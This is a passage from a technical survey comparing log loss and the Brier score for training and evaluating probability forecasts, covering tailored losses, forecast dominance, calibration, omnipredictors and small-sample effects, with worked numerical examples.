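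The difference can be more noticeable to individual users. In the square-root design, someone with a cut-off of 0.7 would decide wrongly in roughly 13% of cases using the log-loss fit and 8% using the Brier fit. With a cut-off of 0.9, the error rates are about 3% for the log-loss fit and 10% for the Brier fit. Elliott and colleagues also conclude that choosing a loss for a misspecified model usually favours some decision makers over others. The asymmetric losses have stronger effects. In the quadratic design, where log loss and the Brier score agree, the loss with weight 1/c gives θ = −0.33 and its mirror image, with weight 1/(1 − c), gives −0.64.

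The small-sample results are mixed. Brier training won most clearly with x from −1 to 4, where it had the better limit and steadier estimates. The middle 80% of its θ values spanned 0.20, against 0.26 for log loss. In the square-root design that span was 0.83 for Brier training and 0.23 for log loss, and the noise cancelled the advantage of the better limit. The 76% in the top row measures how often Brier training won, not by how much. The two sets of estimates there had almost the same centre and spread, so Elliott and colleagues suspect that the improvement was marginal. Over all four designs and five alternative scores, training on the evaluation score beat log loss in 13 of 20 comparisons.

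### Losses tailored to a decision

If a misspecified model has to favour some users, the modeller can choose which ones. *Optimal binary prediction for group decision making* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2010) considers a group of people who face different yes-or-no decisions about the same event, such as the public listening to a rain forecast. It proposes "maximum welfare estimation", which fits the model to maximise the group's total benefit. It also derives conditions under which maximum likelihood (training on log loss) or nonlinear least squares (training on the Brier score) remains best for the group in large samples, even with a misspecified model. For example, a loss remains best if its threshold weights match the distribution of the group's cut-offs and stakes.

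With a single decision maker, the model only has to identify which cases have a probability above one cut-off, which can be much easier than getting the probabilities right. Elliott and Lieli (2013), in *Predicting binary outcomes*, fit the decision rule directly to how bad each kind of error is for the user, and report large gains over existing methods when the models are misspecified.

Hand and Vinciotti constructed an example in 2003 that shows why. The cases are points in a square with one corner at the origin, and the probability of yes is the point's angle above the horizontal axis divided by 90 degrees. The boundary for any cut-off is a straight line through the origin, at 27 degrees for a cut-off of 0.3 and 45 degrees for 0.5. A logistic model with the two coordinates as features can match any one of these lines, but not two at once, because its boundaries for different cut-offs are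 always parallel.

Buja and colleagues recreated the example with 4,000 simulated points. Training on log loss gave a boundary for 0.3 that was at the wrong angle, almost parallel to the diagonal. Training on a loss whose threshold weight peaked around 0.3 gave a boundary close to the true one. With a peaked weight, only errors at forecasts near 0.3 count for much in the balance equation, so the model can be badly wrong elsewhere.

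Hand and Vinciotti had obtained this effect by changing the fitting algorithm to give more weight to cases whose current forecast was near the cut-off. Buja and colleagues showed that this procedure amounts to minimising a proper loss with a bell-shaped threshold weight. As the bell widens, the weight becomes constant and the loss becomes the Brier score. Buja and colleagues prefer weights of the form c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), because this family includes both log loss (α = β = 0) and the Brier score (α = β = 1).

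The gains on real data were smaller. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes in 724 patients. They split the data at random into training and test sets 400 times, using ordinary logistic regression on half of the splits and a loss tailored to high cut-offs on the other half. The tailored loss significantly lowered decision costs at a cut-off of 0.95. At 0.90 the improvement was borderline, and at 0.50 the tailored loss did slightly worse. All 400 splits reuse the same patients, so the test is weak evidence that the result would hold for other patients. Vinciotti and Hand report that a similar "local" method outperformed standard ways of building credit scorecards on banking data.

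Tailoring also makes training harder. With a logistic output, log loss is convex in the parameters, so any minimum the optimiser finds is the lowest one. Buja and colleagues prove that this convexity fails for the Brier score and for the more peaked weights, so training on those losses can stop at a poor solution. They also warn that the estimates can become less stable. The risk is smaller when the forecasts are less spread out around the cut-off than the true probabilities, so they suggest shrinking the model's slopes.

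They expect tailoring to help mainly with rigid models, such as linear ones. Flexible models come closer to the true probabilities, which minimize every proper loss in expectation, so tailoring helps them less.

### When training on the target brings no gain

A model can also be too rigid to benefit. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) study forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a continuous quantity, modelled on the daily return of a financial asset, so their results apply to yes/no forecasts only by analogy. The analogy is close for one of their scores, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most y", added up over every value of y. They compare CRPS with log loss, here minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, and with four scores that measure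 accuracy only in the lower or upper tail of the distribution.

They call a forecast coherent if, on new data, it does at least as well on the score used to train it as any forecast trained on another score. It is strictly coherent if it does better than all the others. In three simulated scenarios, they trained each model on at least 1,000 observations and tested it on 5,000 more.

In the first scenario, returns followed a bell curve whose variance rose after large movements, and the model had the same form. All six training scores gave nearly the same results, with an average log loss between 1.510 and 1.518 and a CRPS between 0.624 and 0.626.

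In the other two scenarios, the true returns had fatter tails than the model's bell curve, and their volatility was more persistent than the model allowed. The two scenarios differ only in whether training could adjust the model's mean or the mean was fixed at zero. The table gives results for the fattest tails, with signs reversed so that lower is better. "Lower tail" and "upper tail" are the scores for the lowest and highest 10% of returns.

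| Trained on | Adjustable mean: log loss | CRPS | Lower tail | Fixed mean: log loss | CRPS | Lower tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 2.335 | 1.248 | 0.568 | 2.335 | 1.248 | 0.568 |
| CRPS | 2.452 | 1.233 | 0.625 | 2.451 | 1.233 | 0.626 |
| Lower tail | 2.752 | 2.120 | 0.520 | 2.329 | 1.257 | 0.565 |
| Upper tail | 2.736 | 2.093 | 0.957 | 2.334 | 1.257 | 0.564 |

When the model's mean was adjustable, training on each score gave the best result on that same score. Training on the lower tail gave a much better lower-tail score than training on log loss did, but the forecasts were poor elsewhere. The gains shrank as the tails of the true distribution became thinner and the model became less wrong. When the returns were close to a bell curve, training on the lower tail improved the lower-tail score only from 0.525 to 0.524.

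With the mean fixed, most of these gains disappeared. Training on the upper tail gave a slightly better lower-tail score than training on the lower tail did, and training on the lower tail gave a better log loss than training on log loss. Martin and colleagues explain that a model that cannot shift its centre cannot fit one tail better at the expense of the other, so the tail scores cannot reward what they are designed to reward. They conclude that training on the target helps only if the model is flexible enough to respond to it. When it is, the gain is larger the more misspecified the model is.

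The reversals with the fixed mean are small. With unlimited data, no model in the family can beat the log-loss fit on log loss, but when training on two scores gives nearly the same fit, sampling error determines which does better on a given data set. Martin and colleagues also calculated how many test observations it would take to detect an advantage from training on the evaluation score. With an adjustable mean, about 20 were enough to distinguish the two tail-trained forecasts from each other, but more than 1,500 were needed to distinguish a tail-trained forecast from the log-loss one. With a fixed mean, even 5,000 were not enough.

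The CRPS was the exception, because training on it gave the same 0.015 advantage with the fixed mean as with the adjustable mean. Restricting the model therefore did not remove the advantage of training on the target in the comparison closest to log loss against the Brier score.

Another experiment in the same paper reversed that comparison. Martin and colleagues combined three simple forecasting models, none of them correct, into a weighted average and trained both the models and the weights on each score in turn. When the random errors in the data followed a bell curve, log-loss training gave a better CRPS than CRPS training did, 0.500 against 0.529. It also did better with skewed errors, which none of the three models could represent, by 0.472 to 0.528. Martin and colleagues attribute log loss's success to its efficiency when the combination is nearly correct, but that explanation does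 not cover the skewed case. They estimated the weights from only 50 forecasts at a time, so sampling error probably contributed to both results.

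## Conditions under which all proper scores agree on which model is better

If one model were better than another on every proper score, it would not matter whether a developer compared them by log loss or by the Brier score. Developers often check whether a model is calibrated, but calibration does not settle the comparison. Suppose an event happens in half of all cases, and two forecasters predict it:

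| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 in half of the cases, 0.8 in the other half | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| B | 0 in 16% of cases, 1 in 16%, 0.5 in the remaining 68% | 0.170 | 0.471 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated. The event happens in 20% of the cases where A predicts 0.2, and B's predictions of 0 or 1 are always correct. Their scores therefore consist entirely of refinement error, yet A has the better Brier score and B has the better log loss.

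Which forecaster is more useful depends on the probability at which a person acts. Someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.1 gains nothing from A, because they would act on both of its forecasts, 0.2 and 0.8. B lets that person skip the 16% of cases in which the event is certain not to happen. Someone with a cut-off of 0.5 learns something from A in every case, but from B in only 32% of cases.

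### Blurring

DeGroot and Fienberg gave a sufficient condition for full agreement in 1983: between two calibrated forecasters, one whose forecasts can be reproduced by blurring the other's is worse on every proper score. (Blurring that loses no information leaves the two tied.)

Suppose a third forecaster, C, hears A's forecasts but, in a random quarter of cases, mishears 0.8 as 0.2 or 0.2 as 0.8. When C hears 0.8, the probability of the event is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so a calibrated C forecasts 0.65. Similarly, C forecasts 0.35 after hearing 0.2. C's Brier score is 0.2275 and C's log loss is 0.647, both worse than A's.

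The same holds for any other proper loss. Let G(p) be the expected loss of a forecast p when the true frequency is also p. For a proper loss, G is concave, meaning that its graph never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. When C forecasts 0.65, A forecasts 0.8 three times out of four and 0.2 otherwise, which averages 0.65. Because G is concave, its average over A's forecasts is at most G(0.65). For the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at both of A's forecasts and 0.2275 at 0.65.

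For calibrated forecasts of a yes/no event, the converse is also true. If one forecaster is at least as good as another on every proper score, then some blurring of the first forecaster's output reproduces the second's. Neither A nor B can be blurred into the other, so neither is at least as good on every proper score. Blurring averages forecasts, and no average of 0.2 and 0.8 can reach 0 or 1, so blurring A's forecasts cannot produce B's. Blurring B's forecasts into A's would require half of all cases to have an average forecast of 0.8. The half with B's highest forecasts contains the 16% of cases at 1 and another 34% at 0.5, which average only 0.66.

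As the share of cases in which B is certain grows, B overtakes A on log loss at 28%, on the Brier score at 36%, and on every proper score only at 60%. Between 36% and 60%, B is better on log loss and the Brier score, but A is still better on a proper score that puts most of its weight on cut-offs near 0.5. A model that does better on both of these common scores may therefore be worse for some users.

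*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends DeGroot and Fienberg's concepts to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

### Murphy diagrams

Real models are seldom perfectly calibrated, and searching for a blurring is hard. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) introduces a test that requires neither perfect calibration nor such a search. It uses the decision problem behind the threshold weights, in which a user with cut-off c loses c from a false alarm and 1 − c from a miss. One computes the average loss of a user who relies on the forecasts and plots it against c. Ehm and colleagues call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who used similar plots in 1977.

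Every proper score is a weighted average of these losses, so a model whose curve is never above another's is at least as good on every proper score. We say that such a model dominates the other. The converse also holds, because the loss at a single cut-off is itself a proper score. The Brier score is twice the area under the curve.

A's curve rises as c/2 up to a cut-off of 0.2, stays at 0.1 until 0.8, and then falls to zero. B's rises as 0.34c to a peak of 0.17 at 0.5 and falls symmetrically. A is lower between the crossings at 0.294 and 0.706, and B is lower outside them. Under the Brier weight, A gains 0.029 in the middle and loses 0.019 at the ends. Under the log-loss weight, A gains 0.059 in the middle and loses 0.088 at the ends.

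On a data set, it is enough to compare the two curves at each forecast value from either model and just below it, because the difference between the curves is linear between neighbouring forecast values.

Dominance can be rare. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters taken from a 2013 paper by Merkle and Steyvers. Each forecaster had probabilities for 21 world events, and only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters showed dominance. One forecaster had the lowest curve over a wide range of cut-offs, but each of four others alone had the lowest curve at some other cut-offs.

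A comparison of recession forecasts gave a clearer result. Over 186 quarters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects experts' probabilities that the American economy is shrinking, had a lower curve at every cut-off than a statistical model based on interest rates. The experts had information from within the quarter that the model lacked. But the 95% confidence bands excluded a tie only at low cut-offs, so the survey's lead at every cut-off in this sample is weaker evidence about future forecasts than it looks.

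Two later papers, *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) and *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017), address this uncertainty with formal tests of whether one forecast does better under every suitable loss. With three or more classes, however, no comparable one-dimensional family of simple scores generates all the proper ones, so a multi-class classifier has no single curve to inspect.

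### Patton's conditions

Agreement can also follow from properties of the models themselves. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) studies losses that are "consistent" for some feature of the outcome, such as its mean. A probability is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1, so proper losses for yes/no events are a special case. All consistent losses give the same ranking if the forecasters use correctly specified models, have no estimation error, and base their forecasts on nested information, meaning that one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking is generally sensitive to the choice of loss.

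Forecasters A and B violate only the last condition. Each gives the correct probability given its information, but neither has all of the other's information. The logistic fits to two groups in the previous section violate the first condition.

Estimation error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.02 in one group and 0.10 in another group of equal size. One forecaster cannot tell the groups apart and always forecasts 0.06. A second can tell them apart but has estimated the first probability from a small sample, and forecasts 0.001 and 0.10. The second forecaster does better on the Brier score, with an average regret of 0.0002 against 0.0016, but worse on log loss, with an average regret of 0.021 against 0.015.

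The Brier score and log loss can also rank two forecasts differently when there are several classes. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) includes an example with true probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and a forecast of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. That forecast has a Brier regret of 0.0075 on the halved scale and a log-loss regret of 0.037. A forecast of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10 would have a slightly higher Brier regret, 0.0081, but about half the log-loss regret, 0.018.

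However, only the better forecast has to make ideal use of its information. Ehm and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Tsyplakov that such a forecast dominates every forecast based on the same information or part of it, no matter how badly the other forecaster used it. This is little help in practice because, as they remark, forecasts are hardly ever ideal.

### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

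One can try to train a model that does well on many losses at once, instead of comparing finished models. A first step is to remove calibration error, which every strictly proper loss penalises.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its forecasts would lower its expected loss. Such a model's forecasts can still be far from the true probabilities. Each leaf of a decision tree can be given any forecast, so training the tree to the minimum of a proper loss calibrates it.

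Logistic regression cannot adjust each forecast value independently. In one counterexample, the event doesn't happen in half the cases, where x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and happens in the other half, where x is spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The logistic model with the lowest log loss is approximately q = σ(1.45x). It forecasts 0.81 at x = 1, but the event happens half the time just below that point and always happens just above it. The logistic family also includes a constant forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

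Neural networks fall between these two cases, since they can represent smooth relabellings but not arbitrary ones. Błasiok and colleagues therefore restrict the adjustment η(q), the amount added to a forecast q, so that it changes no faster than q does. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error s, which is the largest average of (y − q)η(q) over adjustments of this kind with values between −1 and 1. Their theorem is

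s² ≤ gap ≤ 2s.

The proof uses the fact that adding η to the forecasts lowers the Brier score by twice the average of (y − q)η, minus the average of η². The first term is at most 2s, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let β be the average of (y − q)η. Adding βη instead of η lowers the score by at least β². A model that always forecasts 0.7 for an event with frequency 0.5 has s = 0.2 and a gap of 0.04, which equals the lower bound.

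For log loss, the adjustment has to act on the logit, because if it acted on the probability, the gap could be arbitrarily large compared with the calibration error s. With logit adjustments of at most 4 units, s² is at most half the log-loss gap. If no such adjustment lowers log loss by more than 0.0002, then s is at most 0.01, and no smooth relabelling can lower the Brier score by more than 0.02. This bound is loose. If arbitrary relabelling were allowed, the inequality between the two regrets would limit the Brier gain to half the log-loss gap, or 0.0001.

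Błasiok and colleagues suggest that these results explain why many recent networks are calibrated without recalibration. If a simple adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, a deep network could represent it with a few extra layers, and training would probably have found it. They call this explanation heuristic, but they prove a version for training with a complexity penalty. If the family includes every smooth relabelling of its members, and relabelling adds at most λ to the penalty, then training on the Brier score gives s ≤ √λ.

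The theorems assume that training minimises the loss on the whole population. A network that memorises a small training set can have no gap on that set and a large one on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers. The theorems also don't cover refinement, since a model that always forecasts the base rate has a gap of zero.

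### Omnipredictors

An omnipredictor comes with a guarantee about the whole loss. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, introduced the term for a model that someone can train once, before knowing the loss, and adapt afterwards without looking at the data again. Let L be a family of losses and C a class of rival models, each of which assigns a number c(x) to every case. A model f is an omnipredictor for L and C, with error δ, if for every loss ℓ in L there is a function k such that

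expected ℓ of k(f(x)) ≤ lowest expected ℓ of c(x) over all c in C, plus δ.

The function k turns a probability into the input that ℓ takes. For the Brier score it leaves the probability unchanged, and for log loss written in terms of the logit it essentially converts the probability into a logit. The best model in C may differ between losses, so the omnipredictor has to do about as well as the best log-loss model on log loss and about as well as the best Brier model on the Brier score.

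Gopalan and colleagues construct such a model from multicalibration, a concept from research on fairness. They divide the cases into cells and forecast the observed frequency in each cell. The division is multicalibrated to within α if, for every c in C, the absolute covariance between c(x) and the outcome within a cell averages at most α over the cells. Within such a cell, c(x) is of little use for predicting the outcome, so replacing it with its average over the cell would raise a rival's loss only slightly. No single value gives a lower loss in a cell than the one that k derives from the cell's frequency.

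In the two-group logistic example, the covariance between x and the outcome is 0.063 when a single cell contains all the cases. If α is below 0.063, the method must separate the groups. It then forecasts the true probabilities, 0.8 and 0.9, and beats both logistic fits on both scores.

The theorem covers losses that are convex in c(x) and whose slope is at most B over the relevant range. The error δ is 2αB, plus a small extra term for a few losses such as the exponential loss. B is 2 for the Brier score and 1 for log loss as a function of the logit, so δ is 4α for the Brier score and 2α for log loss. The guarantee extends to weighted sums of the models in C. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most W, the error is W times as large.

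In the theorem, the rival models depend on the score. Suppose C contains the individual features, so that the weighted sums are linear functions of them. For log loss, the sum is a logit, and the rival is the best logistic regression. For the Brier score, the sum is the forecast itself, and the rival is the best linear regression. The best logistic model *trained on the Brier score* is not among the rivals, because the Brier score is not convex in the logit. Including it would require adding the logistic models' probabilities to C.

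A later theorem does not require convexity. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), it requires only calibration and multiaccuracy. Under multiaccuracy, which is a weaker condition than multicalibration, each rival has the same loss on real outcomes as on outcomes drawn from the model's own forecasts.

Gopalan and colleagues think it unlikely that the output of ordinary logistic regression can give reasonable guarantees for squared loss, even after post-processing. Their alternative is more demanding. It needs a "weak agnostic learner" for C, a procedure that finds a model slightly better than guessing whenever C contains a reasonably good one. Its running time is polynomial in 1/α, and α may have to be small. For example, α must be 0.0005 to come within 0.01 of the best logistic regression with weights totalling 10. The result is a collection of cells,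 which is usually not a member of C, so a user who needs a logistic regression for its simplicity does not get one.

The guarantee is also relative to C. An omnipredictor nearly matches the best model in C on each covered loss, but it may be poor if every model in C is poor, and it need not dominate models outside C.

### Forecasting in sequence

The guarantees so far assume a fixed population of cases. A second line of work makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so an adversary may choose them. In each of T rounds, a forecaster issues one probability and then sees the outcome.

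A forecaster's external regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single forecast, chosen in hindsight and repeated every round. *U-Calibration* (2023) sets the goal of low external regret under every bounded proper loss at once. Calibrated forecasts achieve this, but calibration is stricter than necessary. Suppose a forecaster predicts each of T fair coin tosses with 0.5 plus a different tiny amount. Each forecast value occurs only once, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the total calibration error is about T/2, even though the forecasts are about as useful as predicting 0.5 every time.

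Dropping the calibration requirement allows faster rates. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, report that a forecaster can achieve U-calibration with regret of order √T, while an adversary can force any forecaster's total absolute calibration error to at least order T^0.543. Over a million rounds, these are about 1,000 and 1,800, ignoring constants. The guarantee excludes log loss, which is unbounded. Its benchmark, the best constant forecast, is also undemanding because it is the overall frequency of the event and does not use features.

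Luo and colleagues cover log loss and the Brier score together, against a harder benchmark, the best relabelling of the forecasts in hindsight. Swap regret is the forecaster's excess loss over this benchmark, so for a proper loss it is the total calibration error under that loss. They call the log-loss version KL-calibration error. The inequality between the two regrets applies here too, so swap regret under the Brier score is at most half the KL-calibration error.

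They prove that an algorithm exists that keeps the expected KL-calibration error over T rounds to order T^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 100 for a million rounds. The same algorithm achieves this rate for every bounded proper loss whose expected value at the true probability is a sufficiently smooth function of that probability, and T^(2/3) for all other bounded proper losses. The proof does not construct the algorithm.

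They do construct an algorithm for a weaker version of the problem. The forecaster draws each forecast at random, and this version measures error by the probabilities of the draws instead of the forecasts actually drawn. The algorithm runs a separate learning procedure for each permitted forecast and combines them in every round. The permitted forecasts are closer together near 0 and 1, where log loss is most sensitive. With a grid of 100 steps, the spacing is about 0.016 near 0.5, while the lowest forecast in the main part of the grid is 0.00025. For the Brier score and similarly smooth losses, the algorithm also controls the error of the actual forecasts, with high probability.

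KL-calibration still measures only calibration error. In the long run, forecasters A and B both have a KL-calibration error of zero per round, so it cannot be used to rank them. Which one is better depends on the users' cut-offs.

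## Why log loss can give the better Brier score with limited data

When the sample is small, training on log loss can give a better Brier score than training on the Brier score itself, though it cannot with unlimited data. This is because the training loss also determines how much chance variation in the training outcomes affects the fitted model.

### Sampling error in a correct model

Suppose the one-parameter logistic model q = σ(θx) is correct, and write v = p(1 − p) for the variance of the outcome in a case with true probability p. A sample of n cases gives an estimate of θ that misses the true value slightly. The miss changes each forecast by xv times its own size, and Brier regret is the square of that change. Averaged over cases, with E standing for the average, the excess over the best possible Brier score is therefore

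excess ≈ E[x²v²] × variance of the estimate.

The training loss affects this only through the variance. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) give the large-sample variance of the estimate obtained by minimizing any proper score in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*. For a single parameter θ, it is J/(nK²), where J is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to θ and K is its average curvature, both at the true θ.

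For log loss the slope is x(q − y), and J and K both equal E[x²v]. For the Brier score the slope is 2x(q − y)q(1 − q), so J = 4E[x²v³] and K = 2E[x²v²]. Substituting gives

- excess after training on log loss: E[x²v²] / (n E[x²v])
- excess after training on the Brier score: E[x²v³] / (n E[x²v²])

and the second divided by the first is

E[x²v] · E[x²v³] / (E[x²v²])².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if v is the same in every case that carries information about θ. So when the model is correct and the sample is large, training on log loss is at least as good for getting a low Brier score as training on the Brier score itself.

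Suppose half the cases have x = 1, half have x = 3, and θ = 1:

| | x = 1 | x = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.731 | 0.953 | |
| v | 0.1966 | 0.0452 | |
| x²v | 0.1966 | 0.4066 | 0.3016 |
| x²v² | 0.0387 | 0.0184 | 0.02851 |
| x²v³ | 0.0076 | 0.0008 | 0.004215 |

The Brier-trained model has about 56% more excess Brier score than the model trained on log loss. With 100 training cases, the excess is roughly 0.0015 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0009 for the other. The unavoidable part of the score is 0.121, so the total Brier scores differ by less than half a percent.

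The gap arises because outcomes at x = 3 are less noisy than outcomes at x = 1. When noise is low, a given difference between the forecast and the observed frequency is stronger evidence that the forecast is wrong, so an efficient method gives it more weight. Log loss does this by, in effect, dividing each squared error by the variance of the outcome, whereas the Brier score weights all squared errors equally.

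The advantage of log loss depends on how much v varies. If v lies between m and M, Kantorovich's inequality limits the ratio to (m + M)²/(4mM). For probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, the limit is 1.008, so log loss gains less than 1%. For probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the limit is 6.8.

A more general result comes from operations research. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare two ways of making decisions from data. The first fits a model by maximum likelihood and then takes the best decision under that model. The second chooses the parameters whose decisions give the lowest loss on the training data. If the decision is a forecast and the loss is the squared error, the first method is log-loss training and the second is Brier training, because the best forecast under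 a fitted model is the model's own probability.

They prove that with a correct model and enough data, the regret from maximum likelihood is no more likely than the alternative's to exceed any given threshold. The result covers models with several parameters and decisions that depend on features. In the example with 100 cases, the worst 5% of training samples give an excess above 0.0036 when training on log loss and above 0.0057 when training on the Brier score.

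### The crossover sample size

When the model is misspecified, training on the Brier score gains a fixed amount from its better limit. Against that stands its extra sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Let R(θ) be the average Brier regret at θ, and let θ_L and θ_B be the best fits under log loss and the Brier score. The fixed gain is δ = R(θ_L) − R(θ_B). Expanding R around each best fit gives, on average over training samples,

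- regret after training on log loss ≈ R(θ_L) + a/n
- regret after training on the Brier score ≈ R(θ_B) + b/n

The constant b is half the curvature of R at θ_B times n times the variance of the estimate. The constant a has the same form at θ_L plus one more term, because R still slopes at θ_L and any bias in the estimate moves along that slope. The two lines meet at

n* = (b − a)/δ.

Training on log loss gives the better Brier score on average when the sample size is below n*, and training on the Brier score does when it is above. If b is no larger than a, there is no crossover, and Brier training gives the better average score at every sample size for which the approximation holds.

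If the true probabilities are instead 0.75 at x = 1 and 0.93 at x = 3, matching the first requires θ = 1.10 and matching the second requires θ = 0.86. The best fit is θ = 0.925 under log loss and θ = 1.014 under the Brier score, with regrets of 0.00064 and 0.00043. The constants are a = 0.089 and b = 0.173, so the crossover is at about 400 cases.

| Training cases | Regret, trained on log loss | Regret, trained on Brier score |
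|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00109 | 0.00129 |
| 400 | 0.00086 | 0.00086 |
| 2,000 | 0.00068 | 0.00052 |

When the model is mildly misspecified, the distance between the two best fits is proportional to the truth's departure from the model, and δ is proportional to the square of that distance. Halving the departure therefore roughly quadruples the crossover. More parameters also tend to raise the crossover, because each adds sampling error to a and b. The square-root simulation by Elliott and colleagues seems to have been close to its crossover at 120 cases, since noise cancelled the advantage Brier training would have had with unlimited data.

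These are averages over training samples, and the result from a single sample can differ. After log-loss training, the regret also contains a random term that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, again because the slope of R is not zero at θ_L. This term averages out over samples, but at 400 cases its standard deviation in the example is 0.00045, about half the average regret.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) derives this expansion in general form. It calls the smaller fixed part and the missing square-root term a "double benefit" of training on the target. When the model is nearly correct, the remaining 1/n term favours maximum likelihood, which also makes very large regrets rarer, up to an error that vanishes with more data. In the 2023 theory, even the slightest misspecification reversed the order of the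 two methods with unlimited data. The crossover formula resolves this puzzle because the sample size needed for the reversal grows without limit as δ goes to zero.

### Slopes in the logit

So far the argument has assumed that training reaches the minimum of its loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores differ greatly in how easy they are to compute with. This difference shows in the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, which is q − y for log loss and 2(q − y)q(1 − q) for the Brier score.

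If the model forecasts 0.001 and the event happens, the slope with respect to the logit is −0.999 for log loss and −0.002 for the Brier score. This forecast's Brier score is 0.998, nearly the maximum, yet training on the Brier score pushes the logit upwards 500 times less strongly than training on log loss. When the event happens, the Brier slope is steepest at a forecast of 1/3, where it is −0.30. Below 1/3, the correction weakens as the forecast gets worse.

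Suppose gradient descent adjusts only this one logit, with a step size of 0.1. Raising the forecast from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 80 steps on log loss and about 5,100 on the Brier score. A developer who stops both runs after 1,000 steps would get a far better Brier score by training on log loss, even on the training data.

In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth describe the same problem for a single artificial neuron, which is the same model as logistic regression. With squared error, the loss surface goes flat wherever the output approaches 0 or 1, even if the output is wrong, while with log loss it goes flat only at the minimum.

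### Convexity and the matching link

Small slopes slow training, and a loss that is not convex can also trap it in a local minimum. In a logistic model, log loss is convex because its curvature in the logit, q(1 − q), is always positive. The Brier score is not convex in the logit. When the event happens, its curvature is 2q(1 − q)²(3q − 1), which is negative for forecasts below 1/3. When the event does not happen, the curvature is negative for forecasts above 2/3.

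The problem comes from pairing the Brier score with the logit link. A link is the function that turns a probability into the raw number the model outputs. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2010) work out exactly which combinations of threshold weight and link give a convex loss. The canonical link of Buja and colleagues, whose slope at each probability equals the threshold weight there, always does. For log loss, that link is the logit, whose slope is 1/(q(1 − q)). The Brier weight is constant, so its canonical link is a straight line, and the model outputs the probability directly. With its own canonical link, each loss has a slope with respect to the raw output that is proportional to q − y.

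Using the Brier score to fit a linear model that outputs the probability directly is ordinary least-squares regression on outcomes coded 0 and 1. The problem is convex and easy to solve, but the model can forecast impossible probabilities such as −0.1 or 1.2. Buja and colleagues therefore recommend a link such as the logit for squared error too, which brings back the flat regions. Using different links for the two losses also changes the set of possible forecasts, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the loss.

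### How many local minima there can be

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in 1995 that the number of local minima in squared error can grow quickly with the number of inputs. For a neuron with d inputs, they constructed n training examples on which squared error has ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs can produce 25 local minima.

The construction places the dip in one example's error where another example's error is flat, so both dips remain when the errors are added. Suppose there is one input and one weight, w. The first example has input 10 and target 0.55, so its error dips near w = 0.02 and is almost constant elsewhere. The second has input 0.7 and target 0.25, so its error dips near w = −1.57, where the first example's error is flat. The total squared error is 0.30 at the bottom of the left dip and 0.064 at the bottom of the right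 one. Gradient descent that starts at w = −1 moves left and stops at the worse one.

Yes/no outcomes can give the same loss surface as the targets of 0.55 and 0.25, up to a scale factor and a constant. One such dataset has 20 cases with input 10, of which 11 are yes, and 20 with input 0.7, of which 5 are yes. Log loss on those 40 cases has a single minimum, near w = 0.013.

Auer and colleagues also show that the bad minima disappear if some weight fits every example exactly, and they leave open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many. In a network with hidden layers, the training problem is not convex under either loss, but the factor q(1 − q) remains in the Brier slope of any network that outputs a logit.

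### When one case dominates

The same factor can protect the Brier fit. Suppose again that the model is correct with θ = 1, and that 100 training cases, half with x = 1 and half with x = 3, match the true frequencies exactly. Either loss then gives θ = 1. Now add one case with x = 10 that was a yes but was recorded as a no. The model's forecast probability of a yes for this case is 0.99995.

| | Trained on log loss | Trained on Brier score |
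|---|---|---|
| Loss on the added case at θ = 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Slope from the added case | 10.0 | 0.0009 |
| New θ | 0.746 | 0.9998 |
| Forecast at x = 3 (truth 0.953) | 0.904 | 0.953 |
| Excess Brier score on the original groups | 0.0026 | below 0.000001 |

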